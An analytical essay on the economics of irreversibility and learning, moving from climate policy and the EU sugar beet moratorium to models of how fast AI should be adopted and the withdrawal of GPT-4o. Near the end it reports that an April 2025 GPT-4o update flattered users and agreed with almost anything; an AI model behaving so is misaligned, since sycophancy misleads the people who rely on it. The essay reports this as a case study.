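In climate policy, both waiting and acting early are hard to undo. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for a very long time, so a country cannot easily undo the effects of delaying emission cuts. A country that cuts early cannot recover the money it spent on power stations and machinery if warming turns out to be mild. *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* (Pindyck, 2006) explains why the first problem favours acting early and the second favours waiting. If only the pollution lasts, the possibility of bad news should drive today's decision, because a government can relax its limits after good news, but tightening them after bad news will not quickly remove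 what is already in the air. If only the equipment lasts, the possibility of good news matters more, because a government that learns the pollution was harmless is stuck with scrubbers it did not need.

Environmental economists had already used the argument for waiting to argue for acting. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied cases where failing to act is the irreversible step. A lake that takes in too many nutrients fills with algae, and the trout may never return, even after the inflow stops, because a less desirable fish has taken their place. If an authority controls the pollution now and later learns that the lake was in no danger, it can let the polluters resume. If it waits, it may lose the trout for good. But the authority cannot recover the cost of an expensive treatment plant, so early control closes an option too.

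### When the prospect of learning changes today's choice

*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives a general test for whether the prospect of better news should lead a planner to do more or less now. The planner chooses how much of something to do now, x, then receives some news, then makes a second choice. Let p be the planner's beliefs after the news, expressed as probabilities, and let J(x, p) be the expected value of the outcome if the planner makes the best second choice given x and p. The test uses the marginal value of x, which is the amount by which J rises if x is slightly larger. If the marginal value is a convex function of p (its graph curves upwards), the prospect of better news raises the best x today. If it is concave, the prospect of better news lowers the best x. If it is neither, the effect can go either way, depending on the kind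 of news.

The proof works because more informative news spreads out the beliefs the planner might reach but leaves their average unchanged, and spreading out the inputs of a convex function raises the function's average value.

One of Epstein's examples is a planner who can pave farmland for highways but cannot turn highways back into farms. Leaving an extra acre unpaved is worth something only if the planner will later wish there were more farmland. Suppose, with invented numbers, that p is the chance that farmland becomes scarce, and that the extra acre is worth 10p − 5 when that is positive and zero otherwise. If the planner will still put p at 0.5 when the second choice comes, the acre is worth nothing. If news will settle the question first, p will become either 0 or 1, so the acre will be worth either 0 or 5, and its average value today is 2.5. A planner who expects news therefore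 paves less, as Arrow, Fisher and Henry found.

In Epstein's model, by contrast, a saver divides wealth between three periods and learns something about the return on savings before making the second decision. Better information makes money carried forward more useful, which is a reason to save more. It also means the saver can expect a better future, which is a reason to spend more now. Which effect is stronger depends on relative risk aversion, a measure of how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as a person gets richer. The prospect of information increases saving if relative risk aversion is below 1, reduces it if above 1, and has no effect at exactly 1.

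Climate policy is closer to the saver than to the farmland. Today's emissions harm people later whether or not they limit what those people can choose. In the simplest models, the limit is that emissions cannot fall below zero, which matters only if people might one day want them to. Pindyck thought negative emissions hard to imagine in practice. Companies now remove carbon dioxide from the air, but on a small scale and at a high price, so this limit is better described as a reversal cost. Ulph and Ulph (1997), in *Global Warming, Irreversibility and Learning*, showed that even the simplest model of global warming meets neither of Epstein's conditions, so his theorem cannot settle whether the prospect of learning calls for lower emissions now. In some situations, that prospect calls for higher emissions. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, in *The irreversibility effect in environmental decisionmaking*,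 reply that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, and that Epstein's theorem covers more problems than earlier work had suggested.

### A precautionary principle, on one condition

Governments agreed in the 1992 Rio Declaration that a lack of full scientific certainty should not be a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) asked when economics supports this precautionary principle. They took it to mean that a society that expects science to improve should put more effort into prevention now than one that does not.

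In the model, people consume a good in two periods, and the good may prove toxic. Any damage comes in the second period and is proportional to total consumption, less whatever has decayed. Between the periods, research reveals something about how toxic the good is. Expecting this research has two opposing effects on consumption today. A society that will know more can match its later consumption to the danger, so it expects to be better off and has less reason to consume less now. But its later consumption will also depend more heavily on what the research finds, and it may want to consume less today as protection against that extra variation.

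The strength of the first effect depends on absolute risk aversion, A = −v″/v′, and the strength of the second depends on prudence, P = −v‴/v″, where v is the utility of consumption and the primes mark derivatives. Gollier and colleagues proved that better information leads to earlier prevention only if P is larger than 2A. With constant relative risk aversion γ and consumption c, A is γ/c and P is (γ + 1)/c, so the condition is γ < 1.

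That is an odd basis for precaution. Someone with a γ of exactly 1 is indifferent between keeping their present consumption and taking an even chance of doubling or halving it, and the condition holds only for people more willing to gamble than that. Gollier and colleagues report that estimates of γ run from 0.1 to 100, and that a value of around 30 is needed to explain the high returns on shares. If the true value is near 30, the prospect of better science is a reason to consume more of the possibly harmful good today, at least while people remain free to adjust later.

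In a numerical example with γ = 0.5, expecting news that will shift even odds to 70–30 lowers the best level of consumption today from 10 to 4. Irreversibility, meaning that people cannot reduce the stock of the toxic good faster than it decays, lowers it further, to below 2. With γ = 1, learning lowers consumption if the irreversibility constraint binds and otherwise has no effect. With γ = 2, the two effects oppose each other, so consumption can rise or fall. Many climate models assume γ = 1 and no binding constraint, which may be why their builders found that learning hardly mattered.

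### Which irreversibility is larger

*Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy* (Pindyck, 1998) gives a numerical example. An industry emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant each year, and 2 percent of the accumulated stock disappears annually. Society can end the emissions permanently by spending $2 billion, none of which it can recover. Each ton in the air now does $20 of damage a year, but that figure changes unpredictably, typically by about 20 percent in a year. The discount rate is 4 percent.

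The policy passes an ordinary cost-benefit test, but society does better to wait until the damage from emissions reaches $32 a ton. Ending the emissions now would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, which leaves $0.5 billion after the cost, and the policy breaks even at damage of $16 a ton. The option to adopt it later is worth more, at $0.78 billion. Greater uncertainty raises the $32 threshold to about $60 if the damage typically moves by 40 percent a year, and to about $101 if it moves by 60 percent.

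The waiting rule helps explain why delay is the better choice even though the pollution accumulates. Another year's emissions do $100 million of damage over time, but postponing the $2 billion saves $80 million in interest. Delay therefore costs $20 million a year, which is small compared with the value of a chance to learn that the $2 billion would be wasted. Waiting adds harm one year at a time, while adopting the policy commits society to the whole cost at once. Even if the pollutant never decayed, uncertainty would still raise the threshold from about $11 to about $21.

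The example depends on some strong assumptions. Pindyck notes that treating the policy as all or nothing accounts for part of the effect. When he allows gradual cuts, each further cut has to clear the same doubled hurdle, but society can make the cheapest ones immediately. He also treats the whole cost as sunk. Much less of it would be sunk under a carbon tax that a legislature can repeal, and the case for waiting would be weaker. The example also assumes that the $2 billion cost stays the same however long society waits, whereas the price of solar panels fell by about 90% in the 2010s, largely because people were building so many of them. When abatement gets cheaper through learning by doing, delaying it also delays the savings.

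Several larger models gave similar results, according to Pindyck's 2006 review. In the first of two studies Charles Kolstad published in 1996, which used a two-period model, the result depended on how fast greenhouse gases decay compared with how fast abatement equipment wears out, and on the expected benefit of abatement. The second added learning to DICE, William Nordhaus's model of the economy and the climate, and calculated the best policy over 20 ten-year periods when warming could be either a big or a little problem. Only the irreversibility of investment in abatement equipment mattered, because temperatures respond slowly enough that people who had emitted too much could always correct this by emitting slightly less later. The prospect of learning therefore made smaller near-term cuts the best policy. In 2003, Fisher and Urvashi Narain also found that the irreversibility of investment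 had a much larger effect than the irreversibility of emissions.

These models leave out catastrophe. In a model by Clarke and Reed, which Pindyck also reviews, a disaster may strike at any time and permanently reduce welfare to zero. If its probability does not depend on pollution, people should pollute more, because they may not survive to suffer the consequences. If the probability rises steeply with the stock of pollution, they should pollute less. Tsur and Zemel assumed that disaster strikes when pollution crosses an unknown threshold, and they also found a strong case for caution. Under that assumption, even a year's delay could do great harm, because pollution might cross the threshold that year. Pindyck objected that economists who included catastrophes assumed them instead of inferring them from evidence, and he concluded that research had not shown whether to cut emissions sharply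 now or go slowly.

Waiting may also not be the best way to learn. Kelly and Kolstad (1999) showed that the ability to learn can justify higher emissions, because we learn more about the effects of greenhouse gas by adding more of it. In *Optimal Learning on Climate Change* (2014), van Wijnbergen and Willems use similar reasoning to argue that people who doubt that humans cause warming should support cutting emissions. A deliberate cut would also be an experiment on the climate, but unlike an increase, it would not leave extra gas that is hard to remove.

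### Sugar beet and the one-euro question

European governments approved no new genetically modified crops for several years after October 1998. In June 1999 several of them declared they would block approvals until the European Union had stricter rules on labelling and tracing. No law imposed the halt, so it became known as the de facto moratorium. Its defenders feared irreversible harm, for example if a modified gene spread into wild plants, but nobody could say how much that harm would cost.

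The economist Justus Wesseler and his colleagues therefore asked how large the irreversible harm could be before immediate approval stopped being worthwhile. Wesseler later called this threshold the "maximum incremental social tolerable irreversible costs". A regulator who uses it only has to judge whether the harm is above or below the threshold, without estimating it exactly.

In *Irreversible costs and benefits of transgenic crops*, Demont, Wesseler and Tollens begin with a farmer who can switch to a new beet only by buying a €1,600 planting machine that cannot be resold. The new beet will bring in either €300 or €100 a year more than the old one, with even odds, and the farmer will know which after a year. At a 10 percent discount rate, investing now is worth €400 on average, while waiting a year and buying the machine only if the gain is €300 is worth €636.

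The waiting rule gives the same margin. Waiting costs the farmer €182 in expected income but saves €145 by postponing the purchase, so c, the net cost of waiting, is about €36. Waiting also gives the farmer an even chance of avoiding a €545 loss. That chance is worth €273, which is €236 more than c.

If the farmer gets a one-time grant of €500 for planting the beet, investing now is worth €900 and waiting is worth €864, so the farmer should plant at once. Demont and colleagues call the grant an irreversible benefit, because the farmer keeps it even after giving up the crop. Each euro of irreversible benefit offsets a euro of irreversible cost. Less exposure to pesticides can also be an irreversible benefit, since a farmer who later returns to the old beet has still avoided some lasting damage to health.

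Demont, Wesseler and Tollens (2003), in *Biodiversity versus Transgenic Sugar Beet*, then scaled the question up to the whole Union, in a study they published in final form the following year. The crop was a beet that survives the weedkillers glyphosate or glufosinate, so farmers can spray a whole field and kill only the weeds. The threshold is:

I* = R + W / h, with h = β / (β − 1).

Here I* is the largest tolerable irreversible cost. W is the net benefit that would stop if farmers gave up the crop, almost all of it extra profit. R is the irreversible benefit from using less pesticide and tractor fuel. The hurdle rate h is always above 1 and rises with uncertainty about future profits. It contains a number, β, that depends on the growth and variability of those profits and on interest rates. In Pindyck's example, the same multiplier doubled the threshold and was a reason to delay regulation,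 whereas here it is a reason to delay the technology.

Demont and colleagues took W from a model of the sugar market and h from beet growers' profits between 1973 and 1995. For R, they valued the harm from pesticides at €0.69 per kilogram of active ingredient. They estimated that each skipped sprayer pass also prevents about €0.40 of climate damage per hectare. The results below are in euros per hectare per year, except for the hurdle rate.

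| | W | R | Hurdle rate h | Threshold I* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 179 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 145 |
| Germany | 179 | 1.57 | 1.36 | 134 |
| United Kingdom | 127 | 1.78 | 1.76 | 74 |
| Finland | 251 | 0.74 | 3.69 | 69 |
| EU average | 199 | 1.59 | 1.67 | 121 |

For the EU as a whole, the threshold is 1.59 + 199/1.67, or about €121 a hectare. This amounts to €103 million a year, which Demont and colleagues put at roughly €1 per household. Accounting for the option to wait lowers the threshold by two fifths, from about €201 a hectare. Finland stood to gain more per hectare than France, but its threshold was less than half as high because its profits were much less certain.

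Continuing the moratorium cost about €169 million a year in lost benefits. That figure is the yearly payment equivalent to the whole future stream of profits, so it is a reasonable estimate of the cost of another year's delay.

The authors drew different conclusions from the same threshold. In the 2003 version, they doubted that the average household would accept the perceived loss of biodiversity for as little as €1 a year, which would make the moratorium right. In the chapter with the farmer, they found it hard to believe that the harm could reach the threshold, because €121 is 76 times the irreversible benefit R, which they took to cover the same environmental effects. But R is the value of spraying and driving less, so it is not really comparable to I* and is a poor guide to the harm from an escaped gene. The review *Environmental implications of gene flow from sugar beet to wild beet*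 (2003) describes how beet plants can spread into places where they are not wanted, and how new weeds can evolve as cultivated and wild beets exchange genes.

A more serious limitation is that the model treats the irreversible cost as known. Only profits are uncertain, so the hurdle rate measures the value of waiting to see whether the beet will be profitable. It leaves out the value of waiting to see what biologists might learn about the harm, which was the main argument for the moratorium. Including that value would lower the threshold.

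In October 2003 the British government's Farm Scale Evaluations, which had compared modified and conventional crops in fields across the country, reported that modified beet fields had fewer weeds, weed seeds, bees and butterflies than conventional ones. The cause was the way farmers used the weedkiller, not the gene. Farmers could therefore undo much of this harm by changing how they sprayed, although weed seeds in the soil would take years to recover. So the delay produced information that mattered to the decision, but the harm it revealed was mostly reversible.

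Meanwhile, American farmers began adopting modified beet widely in 2008, and within about two years it covered roughly 95 percent of their sugar beet land, which confirmed that growers wanted it. Europeans could learn from this without planting anything, including about the weeds that evolved resistance to glyphosate. Resistance can be costly even if it is temporary. Demont and colleagues give an invented example of a modified corn whose target pest becomes resistant for three years and then loses its resistance. Adopting the corn at once is worth €60 and waiting a year is worth €171, because the money lost in the resistant years can't be recovered even though the pest becomes susceptible again. But Europeans could learn less from America about gene flow into wild sea beet, which is native to Europe's coasts.

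The euro figures are now out of date as well. The high estimates of W in some countries reflected guaranteed sugar prices. The Union cut those prices sharply from 2006 and abolished its sugar quotas in 2017. In the late 2010s, seed companies also began selling European farmers a beet that tolerates a different weedkiller and was bred without gene transfer. Keeping the modified beet out of the fields therefore probably now costs much less than €169 million a year.

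European law has made some of these decisions easier to revise. Directive 2001/18 limited each approval to ten years, though letting an approval expire does not remove a gene that has already escaped. The moratorium ended in 2004, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel ruled that it had caused undue delay. Since 2007 companies have been allowed to import food and feed made from one glyphosate-tolerant beet, but European farmers still cannot grow it. A 2015 directive lets each country ban the cultivation of modified crops on grounds other than safety, and more than half of the member states soon used it. As long as pollen does not cross the border, one country can now wait while another plants, and both can learn from the results.

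### Precaution can be irreversible too

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that a principle of avoiding irreversible harm may forbid every available choice. Because time runs in one direction, every loss is irreversible in some sense, including the losses precaution causes. Money spent on abatement can't be recovered, and neither can the harvest from a crop that a farmer was not allowed to plant. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, distinguishes the loss of flexibility that Arrow and Fisher measured from the loss of something so distinctive that no amount of money makes up for it, such as a species. A threshold of €121 will not persuade someone who objects to modified beet because of the second kind of loss.

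Both sides face irreversible losses, but those losses are not necessarily equal. The Union could lift its moratorium at almost any time, and although it could not recover the benefits already lost, the losses would then stop growing. A gene that had established itself in wild beet might keep spreading. The moratorium was therefore the easier mistake to correct, though that advantage can shrink if the delay lasts long enough. In 2012 the chemical company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business from Germany to North Carolina, saying that too few Europeans accepted the technology. Changing the law would not by itself bring such research back. Early regulation of AI raises the same question, since a legislature can amend the law even though companies cannot recover what they have spent on compliance.

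The waiting rule must therefore include both kinds of irreversible cost. Lasting harm that happens during the wait, or because of it, is part of the cost of delay, c. The sunk cost of acting too soon goes on the other side, in the loss L or the reversal cost R. In Pindyck's example, the $100 million of damage from another year's emissions is part of c, and the $2 billion that society might regret spending is part of L or R.

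### When nobody knows the probabilities

The rule also needs a probability, and there may be no good basis for choosing one for a climate threshold or an escaped gene. The OECD chapter points out that waiting can still help, provided it brings better evidence about the probabilities.

We can ask how large the probability would have to be, as Wesseler did for the harm. Waiting is worthwhile if q is greater than c divided by the smaller of L and R. Suppose, for illustration, that the beet might do harm that would cost €10 billion to repair or to live with. A year's delay, at a cost of €169 million, is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1.7 percent chance that the year's research would reveal the harm in time to prevent it. People who cannot agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above 1.7 percent.

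If they can't, there are decision rules that use no probabilities, but these are less neutral than they look. One is to choose the option with the least bad worst outcome. Under this cautious-sounding rule, the planner in the first dam example should build, because the dam yields 20 whatever the canyon proves to be worth, while waiting yields only 15 if the canyon is worth little. Another rule is to minimise the greatest possible regret. A planner who waits may regret losing 5, and one who builds may regret losing 15, so under this rule the planner should wait. In general, the rule favours waiting whenever the cost of delay is less than half the avoidable loss, which is equivalent to assuming that the chance of bad news is one in two. For a harm that is probably very unlikely, that assumption could justify far too much delay.

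## Letting AI spread through the economy before its harms are known

The dam and the sugar beet each needed a licence, so an authority could say yes or no. AI reaches schools, banks and hospitals at different times, and a government can slow or speed up its adoption without banning it. Since 2023, economists have been modelling how fast AI should be adopted, and their advice ranges from delaying for decades to adopting it everywhere at once. Their advice differs mostly because they make different assumptions about how people find out that a technology is harmful and whether they can then stop using it.

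### If time reveals the danger

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) describe an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one whose output grows faster. The new technology may lead to a disaster, after which it does more harm than good in every sector that uses it, but nobody knows at the start whether it will. If it does, the disaster comes at a random date, and each sector using the technology then has some chance of being unable to switch back. In one of their examples, secondary schools might be unable to give up language models even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

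Each year without a disaster is mildly good news, so the planner's estimate of the danger falls over time. A sector should adopt once

N − O > μλη × [O / (ρ − g_O) + (D − N) / (ρ − g_N)].

N and O are the sector's yearly output with the new and old technologies, and D is the yearly damage after a disaster. μ is the current probability that the new technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would arrive if it is, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. The bracket adds the old output that a stuck sector permanently loses to the damage it suffers in excess of the new technology's output. Both losses are discounted at ρ, and the first grows at g_O and the second at g_N.

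This is the earlier waiting rule, with the left side as the cost of delay c, μλη as q, and the bracket as L. Adoption should be gradual because D differs between sectors. The least dangerous sectors switch first, and the others follow as μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old.

In their numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman assume a 20 percent chance that AI is disastrous. They chose this figure, about twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser harms. The disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using AI would then be unable to stop using it. Yearly damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. AI and the old technology start out equally productive, but AI improves by 2.6 percent a year and the old technology by 2 percent. The discount rate is 4 percent. On these figures, AI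 should take about 40 years to reach every sector.

In a sector in the middle of the range, the damage would be three times output. At the start, q is 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or half a percent a year, and L is 193 times the sector's yearly output. Adopting AI therefore carries an expected loss of almost a full year's output every year and brings no gain yet. After 35 quiet years, μ has fallen to about 4 percent. AI would now produce 23 percent more than the old technology, and the expected loss has fallen to the same 23 percent, so the sector should switch.

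If AI improves by 3.8 percent a year instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Acemoglu and Lensman give two reasons why faster improvement lengthens the wait. They assume that damage grows with the technology's capability, so harm also grows faster when the technology improves faster. And when growth is high, most of the benefit lies far in the future, so a delay of a few years loses little of it. In the middle sector, L starts at 1,050 times yearly output instead of 193, and the wait lengthens from 35 years to 48. By then AI would more than double the sector's output.

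I would not put much weight on the 48 years. The present value of a stream that grows forever depends on the gap between the discount rate and the growth rate, which here is only 0.2 percentage points. With a discount rate of 5 percent, the same formula gives this sector a wait of 23 years for the faster technology and 29 for the slower one, so the paradox disappears. The paradox also depends on how damage changes as AI improves. In their *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman show that faster growth calls for faster adoption if damage stays fixed, or if it is smaller than the output AI brings. They argue that many of the feared harms, such as disinformation, get worse as models get better. That is plausible for disinformation but less obvious for the harm to pupils who let a model write their essays, since a better model might also be a better teacher.

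The case for gradual adoption still holds after these changes, but it assumes that society can learn whether AI is safe without using it. On the slower path in the example, no sector should adopt AI for the first 18 years, yet the estimated chance of disaster falls from 20 percent to 9 percent over that time. Acemoglu and Lensman chose this assumption for simplicity, and defend it by saying that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption.

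Left alone, firms would adopt AI too early, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on using AI can correct this if it equals the expected damage to others. If a firm in the middle sector would itself bear damage of 1.7 times its output, out of a total of 3 times, then with the slower technology it would adopt after about 27 years, eight years too soon. The right tax starts at 45 percent of what AI produces in that sector and falls to 9 percent by year 35.

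A government would need to know the damage AI could do in every sector to set a separate tax for each. A single tax for the whole economy delays adoption everywhere but cannot change which sectors adopt AI first, which matters when the most harmful uses are also the most profitable. Acemoglu and Lensman mention social media companies, which might make money from disinformation that ruins a democracy. In such cases it can be better to bar the most dangerous sectors from using AI until a set date and leave the rest free. The government would still need some knowledge of which sectors are most dangerous, but less than it would need to set a tax for each one.

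### If only use reveals the harm

The economist Joshua Gans objects to the assumption about learning in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024). He calls it "lab learning" because it treats AI as something experts can evaluate before anybody relies on it. That approach works for drugs and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how millions of people change their behaviour. A new social media algorithm may seem harmless in a short trial and still have broad effects once everyone uses it. In schools, AI may demotivate students at first by making assessment harder, and later give them a personal tutor, so a short trial might also lead experts to reject something useful.

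Gans therefore supposes that harm comes to light only through use. The model has two periods, and AI brings a benefit b per unit of adoption but may do damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. That chance is zero without adoption, and under full adoption everyone knows by the second period whether AI is harmful.

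The table applies the model to invented numbers, with a benefit of 1, damage of 4, and a discount factor of 0.9 for the second period. In the rows for lab learning, the lab has an even chance of detecting a real harm. Each entry is the optimal fraction of the economy to adopt AI in the first period.

| How people learn | Can adoption be undone? | If the chance of harm is 20% | If it is 28% |
|---|---|---|---|
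| They don't | Either | 100% | 0% |
| Through use | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Through use | No | 69% | 42% |
| In the lab | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| In the lab | No | 0% | 0% |

At 28 percent AI looks like a bad bet, since the expected damage of 1.12 exceeds the benefit. If adoption is reversible, society should take the bet anyway. It expects to lose 0.12 in the first period, but it finds out whether AI is safe, and the 72 percent chance of going on with a safe technology is worth 0.65. With these numbers full adoption is best as long as the chance of harm is below 39 percent. (Gans's manuscript prints the general formula for this threshold with a minus sign where the algebra gives a plus, which makes the case for speed look stronger than it is.)

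If adoption is irreversible, the sectors that make the same discovery are stuck with the harm. The best plan is then a compromise in which an optimist adopts less than he would if there were nothing to learn, and a pessimist may adopt more. An optimist should hold back entirely only in the bottom row, where people learn in the lab and cannot undo adoption. That combination is the closest to Acemoglu and Lensman's.

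The two sides disagree about the waiting rule's q, which is zero if people learn nothing by waiting. In Gans's model, q is zero only if the whole economy waits. In the third row, where the chance of harm is 20 percent, 31 percent of the economy holds back while the remaining 69 percent uses AI and may reveal the harm. For those who hold back, q is therefore 0.2 × 0.69, or about 0.14. Each of them would lose 2.7 if stuck with harmful AI, so holding back avoids an average loss of 0.37. But they also lose 0.37 by holding back, 0.20 in missed benefits and 0.17 because people learn more slowly when fewer use AI. European beet growers were in a similar position when they could watch American fields.

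So some sectors can usefully wait if others do not, and it makes sense for those with the most to lose to wait. Gans's model has no such differences between sectors, and Acemoglu and Lensman's has no learning from use. Testers can find some harms before release, such as whether a model helps people write malware, but other harms can be discovered only through use, such as what happens to a profession when its beginners no longer do entry-level work.

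### Releasing it to a few people first

In Gans's model, the chance of discovering how harmful AI is rises in proportion to adoption, so a small trial teaches little. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, instead assume that the first users teach the most. In one version of their formula, if a trial with a million users would be certain to reveal how harmful AI is, a trial with 10,000 would have a 10 percent chance of revealing it, and one with 250,000 would have a 50 percent chance. Under this assumption, a small trial is nearly always worth running when the risk looks too high for a general release.

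Guerreiro and colleagues propose that a regulator either allow full release at once or require a trial with a limited number of users. After a trial, the regulator would approve the product or withdraw it. Britain's financial regulator has run such trials, known as regulatory sandboxes, since 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach. The researchers report that when they first presented the paper, people often found it implausible that an AI company would hold back a product to learn about its dangers to society. In April 2026 Anthropic did something close to that by giving only selected users access to its Claude Mythos model.

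Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, finds that making companies liable for the harm they cause often works better than banning a technology in advance, because liability makes them take possible harm into account without closing off a technology that may be harmless. Guerreiro and colleagues show that liability does not deter a developer who sincerely believes the product is safe, because that developer expects to pay nothing and releases it. A tax in advance could correct for that optimism, but the regulator would have to know what the developer believes, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism if it lowered their tax. If the regulator requires a trial instead, the developer's beliefs no longer matter.

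Guerreiro and colleagues judge the outcome by the regulator's own beliefs, so their proof that the policy is optimal does not guarantee a good outcome if the regulator is too fearful or too relaxed. They also assume that a release can be undone. They represent irreversible release by giving the second period no weight, which leaves a trial with no value. This is strange, since people who have not yet adopted would still benefit from what the trial reveals, as they do in Gans's model.

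### A speed limit that moves

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models both kinds of learning together. A firm chooses how far to scale up a technology at each date, and information arrives both as the scale increases and as time passes. These two sources of information can depend on each other. A side effect may appear only after enough people have used the technology and enough years have passed, and later evidence may change how earlier evidence should be interpreted.

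The firm knows more than the regulator but has less reason to be cautious, because it may not bear all the harm or may keep a disproportionate share of the gains. Koh and Sanguanmoo propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology at each date that changes as the regulator learns. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. The firm may stay below the cap without paying anything, but may not exceed it. In the table's third row, with a 20 percent chance of harm, the cap would be 69 percent in the first period and, unless harm had come to light, 100 percent in the second.

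Their first theorem concerns the worst case. The regulator does not know what the firm has learned privately or exactly what it wants. Whatever these are, within the limits of the model, the speed limit leaves society at least as well off as if the regulator had steered the technology directly, and no other system of taxes or caps can guarantee more. The intuition is that the firm is always at least as eager to go ahead as society is. If it stops short of the cap, it must have seen something worrying, and society would want it to stop too. If it has seen nothing worrying, it goes up to the cap, which is where the regulator would have gone anyway.

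The second theorem is about whether a regulator will stick to its announced policy. A regulator may announce one policy and later find that another would serve it better, and a firm that expects the change will act on it in advance. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the speed limit is the only policy that has the worst-case guarantee and never gives the regulator reason to replace it partway through.

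Neither theorem gives the level of the cap. To set it, the regulator still has to estimate how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how fast people would learn about it, the same unknowns as in the waiting rule. The model also assumes that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap perfectly. Counting users would be easier than measuring how much a hospital has come to rely on an AI system. In the model, the firm and the regulator also start from the same beliefs, so the theorems do not cover the sincere optimist who worries Guerreiro and colleagues, although a cap would seem to hold back an optimist better than a tax would.

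Most important here, the regulator can freeze the technology at its present level after bad news but cannot reduce it. Much of the case for a speed limit depends on this. If people could drop the technology with little loss, they would risk little by going fast, and by Gans's reasoning they would learn sooner.

Koh and Sanguanmoo note that, apart from any learning, going slowly gives people time to reduce the harm by passing laws or making the technology safer. If their model is extended so that a dangerous technology can become safe over time, more slowly the further it has spread, a speed limit is still the best policy. In the waiting rule, this reduction in harm lowers the cost of delay c, and it may matter even where q is close to zero.

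### Firms that pilot first

Companies face a timing problem even if they ignore harm to others. A firm that rebuilds its work around today's model may be unable to make full use of a much better one next year. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares three choices: deploy now, run a pilot, or wait. Deploying earns money at once, but the firm cannot recover what it spends, and the installed system captures only part of later progress in AI. Waiting keeps the firm's options open but teaches it nothing about its own business. A pilot costs money and earns nothing directly, but it builds skills the firm can use later with whichever model is best.

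A pilot beats waiting exactly when those skills are worth more than the pilot costs. Whether it also beats deploying now depends largely on how much of the later progress the installed system can use. In one of Tewari's examples, AI is expected to become 1.8 times as capable by the next period. If the system can use a fifth of that improvement, deploying now is worth −0.098, waiting 0.014 and a pilot 0.117. If it can use four fifths, because the firm can swap in a new model without rebuilding everything around it, deploying now is worth 0.358 and is the best choice.

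Faster progress can therefore delay full deployment in Tewari's model too, because the firm risks being left with an obsolete system, whereas the planner in Acemoglu and Lensman's model delays for fear of greater damage. As real option theory predicts, uncertainty about future AI models raises the value of waiting and of the pilot but leaves the value of deploying unchanged. The threat of competitors deploying first encourages earlier deployment.

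The numbers are illustrations, not estimates, and Tewari works at a firm that invests in AI. The model assumes that a pilot always teaches a known amount, which may not be true of real corporate pilots. A larger gap is that a firm learns from its pilot whether AI suits the firm. It has little reason to look for harm to its customers' children or to democracy, so even many private pilots could leave the public's q unchanged.

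Exactly what is hard to undo also matters for policy. In a 2025 model, Buhai similarly distinguishes reversible patches from costly pivots. A bank that adds an AI assistant to its existing software can remove it in an afternoon, but a bank that has closed its branches and dismissed its loan officers can't reverse those changes so quickly. A survey would count both banks as "adopters".

### Taking a model away

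In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with almost anything they said. OpenAI later explained that its tests before the release had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. Users made the problem obvious within days, and the company went back to the earlier version. This is almost exactly Gans's reversible case, since use revealed a harm that OpenAI had missed and the company could quickly withdraw the model.

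The next attempt went less smoothly. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. Some users complained that the new model disrupted their work, and others said they had lost something like a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. It retired the model from ChatGPT for good in February 2026, when OpenAI said only 0.1 percent of users still chose it on a given day.

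Switching the model off was technically trivial both times. Withdrawal was hard because of how people had come to use the model and feel about it, which nobody had measured before the first attempt. It became easier during the six months when GPT-5 and its successors were the default, because most people moved over and the final withdrawal affected far fewer of them. This suggests that, unless the harm is urgent, a regulator who wants a product withdrawn may do better to change the default and set a date than to demand immediate withdrawal, though neither approach undoes harm already done.

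The episode is weak evidence about a whole economy, and it probably makes reversal look too easy. GPT-4o ran on computers that OpenAI controlled, so one company could end its use in ChatGPT. Users got another model in the same window the same day. OpenAI still left GPT-4o available to businesses that had built products on it, the users for whom a change is most disruptive. Acemoglu and Lensman ask whether a sector can go back to working without the technology, which nobody had to do when OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the harm came from relying on AI at all, replacing one model with another would not help.

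AI is also harder to abandon when its use is widespread. A hospital that drops its diagnostic software can hire radiologists from other hospitals, but not if every hospital has relied on the software for fifteen years and few people have trained as radiologists. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that each sector has a fixed chance of being stuck, regardless of how long it has used AI or how many other sectors use it. If that chance rises with time and breadth, adoption is easiest to reverse in its early years, which strengthens the case for learning from limited use early on.

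Older technologies give some idea of how hard it is to abandon a technology once it is widely used. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans notes that governments got rid of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants, which had substitutes that could do the same job but cost more at first. Moving away from petrol cars has taken far longer. Electric cars were on the road at the start of the twentieth century but fell behind as engineers spent decades improving the petrol engine. Similarly, after the American navy chose light-water reactors for its submarines, companies developed that design for power stations. Heavy-water reactors, which had been cheaper to run and were probably safer, fell behind nearly everywhere except Canada.

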